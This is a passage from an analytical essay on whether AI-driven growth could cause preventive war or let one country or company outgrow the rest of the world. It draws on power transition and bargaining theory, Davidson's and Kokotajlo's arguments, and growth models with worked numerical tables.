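These results are weak evidence about states. The models' training data probably included a great deal about deterrence and power transitions, so their play may have reproduced those theories rather than tested them. The models also had no population to protect and no allies or domestic opponents to answer to. Small changes in the scenario, such as adding a deadline, had large effects. With a deadline, GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 100% to a third. The study may be more useful as a warning about relying on such models for advice in a crisis.

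### An overtaking follower and an accelerating leader

In classic power transition theory, the follower grows faster than the leader. AI could cause this, but it could also speed up the growth of the state that is already strongest. The two cases lead to different predictions. Suppose, for example, that the United States has 100 units of resources and China has 65.

If China grows faster than the United States, the situation resembles the one the theory describes. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, note that people now routinely compare China with the Germany of a century ago. The table shows how many years China would need to reach different shares of American resources. As a rough guide, the two are close enough for a transition war when China has between 80% and 120% of American resources.

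| Growth gap in China's favour | Reaches 80% | Reaches parity | Reaches 120% | Time between 80% and 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10 | 22 | 31 | 20 |
| 8 points | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| 20 points | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 50 points | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

At a gap of 2 points, the two countries would spend about 20 years in this range, but at 50 points they would pass through it in about ten months. The historical tests offer little guidance on a transition that fast. It would leave less time for a crisis to arise, but also less time to negotiate the concessions that Kim and Morrow expect to prevent a war. Allies that added 40 units to the American total and grew at the American rate would delay parity by about four years at a gap of 8 points, but by only eight months at 50.

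If the United States grows faster than China, China never reaches parity. It would fall from 65% of American resources to half in about three years if the growth gap were 8 percentage points a year, and in about six months if the gap were 50 points. In Kugler and Zagare's terms, the two countries would move back towards the first stage, in which the leader is far ahead and war is unlikely. Houweling and Siccama argue that a war between two powers spreads more easily when power is widely dispersed, so an accelerating leader might also make a war less likely to spread by concentrating power.

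But even without war, the leader would be unrestrained. Kugler and Zagare write that in the first stage, the leader should be able to get whatever it wants from the weaker state with little loss to itself. So even if power transition theory is right that an accelerating leader makes war less likely, China and other states may still have to accept the leader's demands.

Preventive-war reasoning predicts more danger in this case. According to Levy, a state's motive for such a war depends on how fast and how far it expects to decline, how likely it thinks a later war is, and its chances of winning now with acceptable losses. Rapid American growth would give China more reason to fear the future. But China would already be the weaker side, and both countries have nuclear weapons, so its chances of winning with acceptable losses would be poor. The danger therefore depends largely on whether China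 could aim for something less than victory, such as slowing American AI development.

The declining state's type of government may also matter. According to *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, whereas no democracy had ever started one against a rising challenger. If that pattern holds, the danger of preventive war is greater when China falls behind than when the United States does. Power transition theory, by contrast, expects calm when China falls behind. But the pattern is based on few historical power shifts, none of which involved growth as fast as AI might produce.

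Organski and Kugler found that defeated states make up their losses in less than two decades and return to where they would have been without the war. If so, either country has a reason not to attack, because a preventive war would only delay its rival. But when growth is very fast, a delay of a few years may be all the attacker wants.

The historical record does not settle which theory is right about an accelerating leader. In Houweling and Siccama's data, unequal pairs fought in 17 of 75 cases, but the figures do not separate pairs whose power gap was widening from those whose gap was narrowing or steady. A direct test would compare how often each group fought.

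Which country counts as the leader depends on how the economies are measured. The American economy is larger than China's at market exchange rates but smaller after adjusting for price differences. On the second measure, rapid AI growth in the United States would be a case of it overtaking China. Whether power transition theory then predicted danger would depend on how satisfied the United States was with the existing order.

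## The case that a rising power cannot promise restraint, so others fight early

War between a rising state and a declining one harms both, so both should prefer a settlement. Power transition theory does little to explain why they might fail to reach one. That question is central to the bargaining theory of war, which treats fighting as a breakdown in negotiation. When power is shifting, the theory attributes the breakdown to a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later be able to break it and gain by doing so. A state that outgrows its rival may want peace now but cannot guarantee its own restraint later.

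### Why war is a puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an example in which two states have $100 to divide. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so war is worth $30 on average to each side. Any split that leaves both with more than $30, such as $65 and $35, is better for both than fighting.

More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and that war would cost the two states c_A and c_B, measured as shares of what they are disputing. Both prefer peace if it gives A a share between

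p − c_A and p + c_B.

This range exists however strong A is, because war always causes some loss. If A grows stronger, the range shifts but does not disappear, so the two states could in principle adjust the division to match. The result assumes that A has one true chance of winning (even if estimates of it differ), that neither state likes gambling for its own sake, and that the states can divide what is at stake.

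On this view, an explanation of war must show why the states missed a bargain that both preferred, not only that a shift in power made war attractive. Fearon finds two convincing reasons. One is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve, and a motive to exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew better than Russia's how good the Japanese army was. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply told them, and revealing how Japan planned to win could have spoiled the plan. The other reason is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side has private information.

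Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that private information explains some wars poorly. If it were the only obstacle to a settlement, a state that knew exactly what its rival wanted would always rather concede than fight. But in 1939, British leaders became less willing to satisfy Hitler's aims as they became surer of them. Private information also does little to explain long wars, because both sides usually know each other's strength after a few years of fighting. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

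### Why a promise of restraint fails

In Fearon's model of preventive war, state A makes a demand in every period, and state B accepts it or fights. A's chance of winning a war rises once, after the first period, and both states know this in advance. The winner of a war gets its preferred outcome permanently.

The rising power, A, wants to avoid a war while it is still weak, and it can offer its rival, B, all of the first period's benefits. But from the second period on, A will demand the most that B would give up without a fight, and nobody can enforce an earlier promise to demand less. B therefore attacks in the first period if a war now is worth more to it than all of that period's benefits plus what A will leave it later.

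B may fight early because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. Fearon gives the example of Russia before 1914, which might have promised not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans in order to avoid a preventive attack. But once Russia was stronger, it would have had reason to pursue a somewhat more aggressive policy, and Austria-Hungary would have had to tolerate it, so the promise was not worth making. Fearon does not claim that this problem alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, so their fear of its growth mainly made them more willing to risk a war.

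A simple version of the condition uses three quantities. Let the benefits in dispute be worth 1 in each period. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a state puts on the next period relative to this one, and let d be the fraction of the benefits that a war would destroy for good. A state that would win with probability p can then expect from war

W(p) = p(1 − d) / (1 − δ).

If the rising state sets the terms, it will leave the declining state with no more than its war value in the next period. The declining state therefore fights when

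W(p today) > 1 + δ × W(p tomorrow).

Suppose δ is 0.9 and war destroys 20% of the benefits. All present and future benefits are then worth 10, and W(p) is 8p. A declining state with a 60% chance of winning today can expect 4.8 from war. If its chance will fall to 50%, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.6, so it fights. If its chance will fall only to 55%, peace is worth up to 4.96, so it does not fight. War becomes the better choice if its chance will fall below about 53%.

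Powell derives a stricter condition, one that guarantees war no matter who makes the offers. From tomorrow on, the rising state will not accept less than its own war value, but it could concede everything above that. If B is the value of all benefits, here 10, the declining state is certain to fight when

W(declining state today) > 1 + δ × [B − W(rising state tomorrow)].

By this test, a fall from 60% to 50% does not make war certain. The chance of winning would have to fall below 28%.

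The most that peace can be worth to a declining state that could get 4.8 from war now:

| Its chance of winning next period | Rising state sets the terms | Declining state sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4.96 | 6.76 |
| 50% | 4.60 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 3.88 | 5.68 |
| 25% | 2.80 | 4.60 |

The columns differ because peace in the next period saves 2 units that a war would destroy, and whichever state sets the terms can keep those units. Powell describes bargaining power as a cushion against adverse shifts. In most real negotiations, neither side could fully dictate terms, so the threshold would probably lie between 28% and 53%.

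The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the fall from 60% to 50% takes two periods, reaching 55% after the first, neither step leads to war even when the rising state sets the terms. The rising state has an extra period to compensate its rival before the shift is complete.

Powell also identifies a cause of war that needs no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer one costly war to paying for deterrence forever. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In Powell's model, if the states are very patient, at least one of them prefers war when fighting would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two together spend on arms.

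Unequal growth can make this worse. Suppose a state must match the military spending of a rival whose income grows 8 percentage points a year faster and who spends a constant share of it on arms. The share of its own income that the slower state spends on arms doubles in about nine years. If the gap is 50 points, that share doubles in less than a year and a half.

### Slow shifts that persist

Ordinary economic growth rarely changes the odds of victory by ten points in a year. But Krainin shows in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that a slow shift can also cause war if it lasts long enough, and that the war may come after the shift has begun. This result depends on states foreseeing the whole shift and caring about its distant effects.

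Extending the arithmetic above shows why. Suppose states value next year's benefits at 99% of this year's, so that all present and future benefits together are worth 100. The declining state's chance of winning starts at 60% and falls by two points a year for 25 years, to 10%. War now is worth 48 to that state. If it looks only one year ahead, peace could be worth as much as 67, so a deal seems easy.

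In 25 years, however, the rising state could expect 72 from a war, which is worth 56 today. The declining state needs at least 48 and the rising state at least 56, for a total of 104, but there is only 100 to divide, so no peace that lasts 25 years can satisfy both. If the states valued next year's benefits at only 90% of this year's, the same shift would not rule out such a peace, because the rising state's later strength would be worth little today.

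Suppose that each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined resources, that the declining state starts with 60% of those resources, and that war destroys a fifth of the benefits. The table shows the smallest lasting growth gap, in percentage points a year, at which the declining state fights.

| Value of next year's benefits relative to this year's | Rising state sets the terms | Declining state sets the terms |
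|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 8 |
| 97% | 8 | 24 |
| 95% | 14 | 41 |
| 90% | 29 | 84 |

A gap of 8 points is enough for war between very patient states, whoever sets the terms. Impatient states can avoid war at gaps several times as large. Whether growth is dangerously fast therefore depends on how far ahead leaders look, and a leader who expects to leave office in a few years may not look far. The figures also depend on how strongly resources affect who wins a war. If the odds of victory rise with the square of the ratio between the two sides' resources, a starting chance of 60% corresponds to half the gap in every row.

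The benefits in these models stay the same size, which is an odd assumption for a world of rapid growth. If they grew by 5% a year, a state that valued next year's benefits at 90% of this year's would behave almost as if it valued them at 95%. Shared growth makes no difference to the ratio between two sides in the balance-of-power arithmetic, but it makes war more likely in these models, because what the rising state can offer today shrinks relative to what will be at stake later.

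War can come after a delay if the shift in power speeds up. In the earlier example, where δ is 0.9 and the rising state sets the terms, suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60% to 57% and then to 45%. In the first period, war is worth 4.8 to the declining state, while accepting a concession and waiting is worth up to 5.1, so a large enough concession can keep the peace. In the second period, war is worth 4.56 and peace at most 4.24, so the declining state fights. An actor that starts small and compounds will often shift power slowly at first and then faster. Years of peace early in its rise are therefore weak evidence that its rivals accept that rise.

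### Visible and hidden investment

In the models so far, power shifts whether or not either state chooses it. In Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (*International Organization*, 2014), one state instead chooses whether to invest in military strength that will arrive later. The other state receives a possibly unreliable signal of that choice and can attack before the new strength arrives.

If the signal is perfect, there is no war. An investment large enough to justify a preventive attack would provoke one, so the first state does not make it. In the earlier example, the state that might rise has a 40% chance of winning a war today and could raise this to 50% by investing. It can keep benefits worth 5.2 in peace if it does not invest, but can expect only 3.2 if it invests openly and its rival attacks.

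A successful secret investment, by contrast, would be worth about 5.9 minus its cost. The state is therefore tempted to arm in secret and finish before its rival can respond. Its rival knows this and may attack on suspicion, sometimes when the state has not invested. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not arming. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified largely by weapons programmes that Iraq turned out not to have.

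This narrows the case for early war considerably. If rivals can see a dangerous build-up coming, the threat of attack may be enough to stop it. But this argument applies only to shifts in power that a government can choose to forgo, such as a weapons programme. Economic growth comes from millions of private decisions that no government could easily reverse to reassure a rival.

A government could show restraint in AI research by declining to build a large data centre, but its rivals would find it harder to observe whether it was improving its software. By Debs and Monteiro's logic, growth from better software is therefore more likely than growth from new data centres to lead rivals to attack on suspicion.

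### Bargaining over power itself

A rising state that can't credibly promise restraint may be able to give up some of its future strength instead. Fearon notes that the state can gain from this, since it may avoid being attacked. Similarly, in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to allow others compensating gains.

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory. The territory each holds in one period determines its chance of winning a war in the next. Even though each concession invites another demand, the states never fight if they can divide the territory finely and a small transfer changes the military odds only slightly. In each period, one state demands the most that the other would give up rather than fight.

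Peace of this kind does not guarantee survival. If additional territory has little effect on the odds, the concessions lead to a stable division. If it has a large effect, the state that starts out larger gradually absorbs all or nearly all of the other.

War becomes possible when a small concession causes a sudden jump in military strength, as control of a mountain pass might. In Fearon's version, even a small jump can be enough if the states are patient. Powell shows that this depends on how the model treats the losses from war. If war destroys a fixed fraction of all future benefits, and the state making concessions has the bargaining power, the jump must be much larger, at least 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of those benefits.

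Chadefaux's *Bargaining over Power* (*International Theory*, 2011) models two fully informed states and shows that shifts in power never lead to war if the states can negotiate over the sources of their power. A rising state can partly disarm, accept a demilitarised zone or abandon a weapons programme. So if a shift leads to war, such negotiations must have been impossible or too burdensome.

The rising state can avoid war by giving up a small part of its rise. In the running example, a rise from 40% to 50% leads to war when the rising state sets the terms, but a rise to 47% does not. By giving up those three percentage points, it can secure benefits worth about 5.2 instead of the 3.2 it could expect from a war.

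A state might refuse such a bargain, according to Chadefaux, because of other rivals, domestic politics or the difficulty of trading some kinds of power. If it weakens itself to reassure one neighbour, it may become vulnerable to another. Its voters or generals may not let it limit itself. And some sources of strength, especially know-how, are hard to hand over in measured amounts.

A single sacrifice solves the problem only if power shifts once. If the rising state keeps growing faster than the others, it has to keep making sacrifices, as with the transfers in Niou and Ordeshook's example, unless it gives up the source of its faster growth.

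### When the stronger state controls the weaker one's growth

The declining state is usually the one with a motive to fight early. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, *Journal of Politics*, 2020) describes how a rising state can have that motive instead. In its model, a stronger state can limit a weaker state's economic growth. The weaker state may fight even though its power is rising, because it could grow faster outside the stronger state's control.

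Japan in 1941 shows how this could happen. It had industrialised quickly, but it imported most of its oil from the United States. That summer, the American government froze Japanese assets and cut off the oil. Japan could accept American terms and remain dependent, or try to seize its own supply in Southeast Asia. It chose the second, and in December it went to war against a much larger economy.

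Better terms might prevent such a war, but the stronger state has trouble credibly promising them because it can tighten its control again whenever it likes. It also has reason to keep the weaker state dependent, because a more prosperous rival would be harder to control and could demand more.

The argument applies only if the weaker state depends on the stronger one for its growth and can reasonably hope that war will end that dependence. Under those conditions, limiting a rival's growth instead of fighting it is risky, because a coalition that withholds fuel, chips or markets from a fast-growing rival may give it a reason to attack before the restrictions take effect.

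### Third parties, uncertainty and the costs of war

The worked examples involve only two states, so they leave out the allies and third powers that can make early war less tempting. They also treat each state as a single decision-maker, but divisions within a state can make war more likely. Powell shows that leaders may fight if victory would help them stay in power, even when a settlement would leave their country as a whole better off.

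Everyone in the basic models also knows how fast power will shift. Suppose instead that the declining state in the main example thinks its chance of winning may fall from 60% to 50%, or may not fall at all. If the rising state sets the terms, the declining state should attack only if it is at least 72% sure of the fall. Otherwise it does better to take a concession and see what happens. Forecasts of growth from AI are rarely that certain, so rivals have a reason to wait, but waiting is riskier when the leader may be growing faster.

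The models treat war as a lottery in which the winner permanently takes everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem, short of destroying one of the states. Organski and Kugler's finding that defeated states usually recover within two decades suggests this objection is serious, because a war that only delays a rival's rise is worth less than the models assume.

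Nuclear weapons matter even more, because they change how much a war would destroy. If δ is 0.9 and the declining state has a 60% chance of winning, it never fights a war that would destroy more than five sixths of the benefits, however steep its coming decline. If it can set the terms, the limit falls to one third. A full-scale nuclear war would probably exceed both limits. But sabotage or a limited strike on a rival's AI programme might destroy far less, if the conflict did not escalate.

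## The case that one AI leader could outgrow everyone else

The bargaining models assume a shift in power and describe how states respond to it. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AI could produce a self-reinforcing shift. The largest economy would grow fastest because of its size, and would end up producing almost everything.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination." Davidson describes a purely economic route to one, rather than the obvious military one, so the leader need not attack anyone or break any international norm. He calls the argument speculative and deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

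### How growth can speed up

Under superexponential growth, in which the growth rate rises over time, a larger economy can pull further ahead of a smaller one even when both follow the same law of growth. The world economy has sped up like this before. According to Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. He explains this with a loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year.

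AI could restore the feedback loop between output and labour. A country can't use its output to buy more workers, but it can buy chips and robots. If these do the work of people, the country can turn output into more labour, which raises output again. In 2021 Davidson judged growth of more than 30% a year by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

His later essay on outgrowing the world uses a simple formula for such growth:

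Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. The formula follows from assuming that the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.01 and starting outputs of 2 and 1:

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
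| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 51 |

Had both grown at one fixed percentage, the ratio would still be 2.

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, which is impossible. Shortages of energy or materials, or the limits of technology, would slow it down first, so a lot depends on how far growth runs before that happens. If the leader starts with r times the output of everyone else and then multiplies its own output by G, the formula implies a new ratio of

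1 + (r − 1) × G.

The leader's share of the total, by how much its output has grown:

| Starting share | Output doubles | Grows 10-fold | Grows 100-fold | Grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 67% | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 79% | 93% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

A bare majority gives a leader little added advantage unless output grows by a very large factor. The table also assumes strong acceleration, with growth rates rising in proportion to output. If they rose only with the fifth root of output, a leader that started at twice the size of the rest would be about five times their size after growing 100-fold. Under Davidson's formula, it would be 101 times their size.

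With this kind of growth, an actor's growth rate also depends on how much it already has. The timing of a loss therefore matters a great deal, which it wouldn't if the gap in growth rates were constant. If the larger economy in the example lost half its output in year 0, the two would be equal and its advantage would be gone for good. Losing half its output in year 40 would set it back ten years, and in year 49 only one year.

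### From the largest country to the largest trading bloc

Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy than like the separate economies considered so far. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries formed one trading bloc, that bloc would start three times as large as the United States and would outgrow it. Under the rule above, the American share of world output would fall to 10% by the time the bloc had quadrupled its output.

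A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. That is also the threshold for predominance in the static models, although here a majority lets an actor grow faster and does not imply that it would win a war. The others can deny it that advantage without fighting, as long as they keep trading with one another.

Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States from a quarter to about 70%. A quarter cannot rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be 73%. The precedent is weak because Britain started from a very small share and never came near half.

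A bloc of countries would need less growth to outproduce the rest of the world. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and Davidson thinks China might pass half if it took the lead in AI.

A majority of world output helps a leader only if it can manage without the other countries, and no country is self-sufficient. The most advanced chips, for instance, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that produced more than half of the world's output would still do so after the break, and it could use the threat of one to negotiate trade that preserved its lead. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely. Once economies double every year or faster, he argues, a short period of slower growth may seem a small sacrifice for dominance.

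The assumption of equal losses favours the leader, though. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of total output and loses two thirds of it, while the others lose only half of theirs because they can still trade among themselves. Both sides then have the same output, so the leader no longer has a majority.

Davidson also considers the objection that excluding some actors sets a precedent for excluding more. If 100 actors had equal shares of the world economy, any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and 14 of those 26 could exclude the other 12. If this continued, only two equal actors would be left. Anyone invited to join the first 51 therefore has reason to fear being dropped later, and may prefer a world in which nobody is excluded. The same foresight protects weak states in Niou and Ordeshook's model.

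Davidson doubts that this would hold a bloc back. Its members might take the risk, or might share an ideology, such as democracy, that gives no smaller group a reason to break away. AI might also help them make binding promises never to split. Wagner's warning about enforceable agreements applies here, since members who could trust one another completely would have less reason to spare outsiders. If the leader is one country, its government can stop half the economy from excluding the other half. Davidson finds the arguments from ideology and from government power the most convincing.

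### Keeping the technology at home

The objection that troubles him most is diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to its followers. Followers can often copy technology that the leader had to discover, and in the past copying has helped poorer countries catch up.

AI might even strengthen this tendency. If AI makes mental work abundant, the scarce inputs will be factories, machines, raw materials and manual workers, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers. The first generation of advanced robots would then come largely from factories abroad, and those robots could build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that would enrich both its companies and the country.

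Davidson therefore concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he does not know whether it would. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is the most likely to try, by extending its export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group might also do it after seizing power in a coup, if it had obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy.

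Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Davidson online that secrecy would take much less effort than this once AI systems did the research. People leak, spy and copy at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced at 100 times the normal pace, a rival that needed six months to take a product apart and learn to make it would fall another 50 years of ordinary progress behind in that time. The rival would also have hardly anyone to spy on, because no human would need to know the important secrets. Kokotajlo expects a company could stop its AI systems from leaking secrets far more easily than an industry can silence its employees.

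Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he thought technology spreads mostly through selling products and publishing results. He also didn't see why AI should speed up invention more than imitation, since an imitator starts with extra clues. The disagreement turned out to come from different assumptions about the followers. Davidson had assumed they would have powerful AI of their own or could buy it, while Kokotajlo had assumed the leader's rivals would have nothing comparable for months.

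Davidson conceded that in that second scenario, followers might well copy too slowly to keep up. But he expects the burst of progress in AI software to end eventually, and the followers' AI to then become about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories took many more years to multiply after that, the followers would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expects the two stages to overlap, so that the leader already has more than half of the economy that matters for further growth when its rivals' AI catches up. He thinks even a small country could gain that share if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

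Much of this disagreement depends on how fast physical production can double. If a leader has six months before the followers' AI catches up, and the followers' output stays flat until then, a country with a quarter of world output has to triple its own to reach half, which means doubling it in less than four months. A country that starts with 1% has to double its output about every four weeks. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double in about one year soon after AI can do all human work, and at that pace the country with a quarter would reach only 32%. He accepts that the pace could be much faster after a burst of software progress, but he would need evidence about robots that nobody has yet.

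The leader would also need help from companies it doesn't control. Davidson thinks a firm like ASML could demand a large share of the gains, or wait six months and deal with a follower instead. Kokotajlo expects the leader's AI to overcome this obstacle, for example by buying the firm or outbidding it for its suppliers. The firm also gains less by waiting if the leader's monopoly lasts longer.

### Unclaimed resources and a single company

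Davidson also argues that a country could pull ahead of the others even if growth does not accelerate, by seizing resources that nobody owns, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest would have a far larger economy than any on Earth.

If each country took space resources in proportion to its output, a leader with 60% of the world economy would get 60% of them and its share would not change. The leader would gain only if an early start let it take nearly everything. Davidson considers this possible but does not conclude whether it would happen, partly because other countries would have good reason to resist.

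Even dividing the solar system's resources in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has reached 90% of world output through better technology. As it approaches the limits of what technology can do, the others catch up and its share falls. But if it claims 90% of the solar system's resources before then, the others would still have only a tenth of those resources even if they matched its technology.

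*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* also considers whether a single company could do this, which Davidson thinks unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before its rivals did and then buying up most of the world's AI chips. It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, which he puts at about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month, because nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. If its capital doubled every year, it would need almost nine years.

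Davidson at first thought monthly doubling was unlikely. He became less doubtful after deciding that the nine months should be counted from the end of the burst of software progress, when the company would have far better AI. A company can refuse trades that help its rivals more easily than a country can, because a country would have to restrain thousands of competing businesses. But the company would depend on its government not to intervene, and the government would have strong security reasons to intervene.

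None of this shows that an economic lead would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised this objection with Davidson. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson acknowledged that his essay had overlooked the point. An actor with a large enough technological lead might one day be able to destroy or block a rival's nuclear forces, but we can't infer that from its share of world output. Countries without nuclear weapons would have less protection.

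### Would growth accelerate that far?

All of this assumes a great acceleration, and most economists do not expect one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They typically forecast American growth of 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance that, by 2030, AI would outperform all humans at many tasks and robots would be able to do nearly all domestic and factory work. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%.

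Growth of that kind would change shares of world output slowly. If the United States grew at 3.5% a year and everyone else at 2.5%, its share would take about 110 years to rise from a quarter to half. If it grew at 7% instead, that would take about 24 years.

The economists reasoned that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity. Several also expected human labour to remain a bottleneck. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to this last point.

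Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work it out in a model in which every task in the economy is essential. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite, because the scarcest tasks hold it back. They call these tasks weak links. If AI performs tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and does so at infinite productivity, total output rises by a factor of

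(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Increase in total output when AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks:

| σ | Software (2% of the economy) | Cognitive work (a third) | Nearly everything (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | × 1.01 | × 1.2 | × 3.6 |
| 0.5 | × 1.02 | × 1.5 | × 20 |
| 0.75 | × 1.06 | × 3.4 | × 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If that value is right and growth stopped at a factor of 3.6, then under Davidson's formula a leader starting with 51% of world output would reach only 53%, and one starting with 60% would reach 74%.

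The last column depends enormously on σ, however, and the calculation leaves workers where they are. In practice, people whose tasks AI took over could move to the tasks that remained. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for this in a model of AI research. If humans must still do a share 1 − α of the tasks, research capacity cannot exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

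where L is the number of human researchers. With σ at 0.3 and 95% of tasks automated, the cap is 72 times what the humans could do alone. If a similar cap applied to the whole economy, a leader could go from 51% to about 80%, or from 60% to 97%. A bottleneck can therefore stop an explosion and still leave room for one country to pull far ahead.

Some bottlenecks may be physical. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour stays essential if at least one indispensable physical task can't be automated with any amount of computing power. The model assumes that such a task exists, but whether one does is an empirical question about robots.

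Jones and Tonetti also simulate the whole path, with automation and research speeding each other up. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and output becomes infinite around 2060. But if people must always do some of the tasks, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at them. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), from the blog Bayesian Investor, objects that automation comes too late even in the faster scenario, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

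In the slower simulation, a future that ends in explosive growth and one that ends in stagnation look the same for about 75 years. Rivals might therefore learn very little from early growth figures about whether the leader will pull far ahead of them.

Other models make an explosion look more likely. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two feedback loops, in which progress in one field of research helps others and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough, but in Jones and Tonetti's simulation it spreads too slowly.

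The case depends partly on whether AI software could keep improving itself faster and faster. Researchers often summarise this with a number, r, which compares the growth in research effort from better AI with the growing difficulty of further improvement. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, based on past progress. It describes the evidence as mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process. It also concludes that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start the process, though newer systems are probably getting close.

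Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives software improvement alone about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration, compared with about 65% for improvement in chip technology alone and about 80% for growth in chip production alone. These estimates are based on judgement.

In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that economic growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Automating research would bring that about sooner but might not be enough on its own. A leader in AI research would therefore need factories and robots to outgrow the world, and most of the world's factories are in other countries.

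## The case that followers catch up, and what AI data show so far

A leader can pull away only if its followers grow more slowly. For much of the past century, several countries grew faster than the leading economy. Japan's economy grew by nearly 10% a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and China's by about as much for three decades after 1978, while American growth averaged between 3% and 4%. South Korea, one of the world's poorer countries in 1960, is now rich.

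Economists call this catch-up growth. It relies on copying, so it usually slows as the follower gets closer to the leader and has less left to copy. But states can restrain a leader without overtaking it if they keep the growth gap small.

### Why AI may be easy to copy

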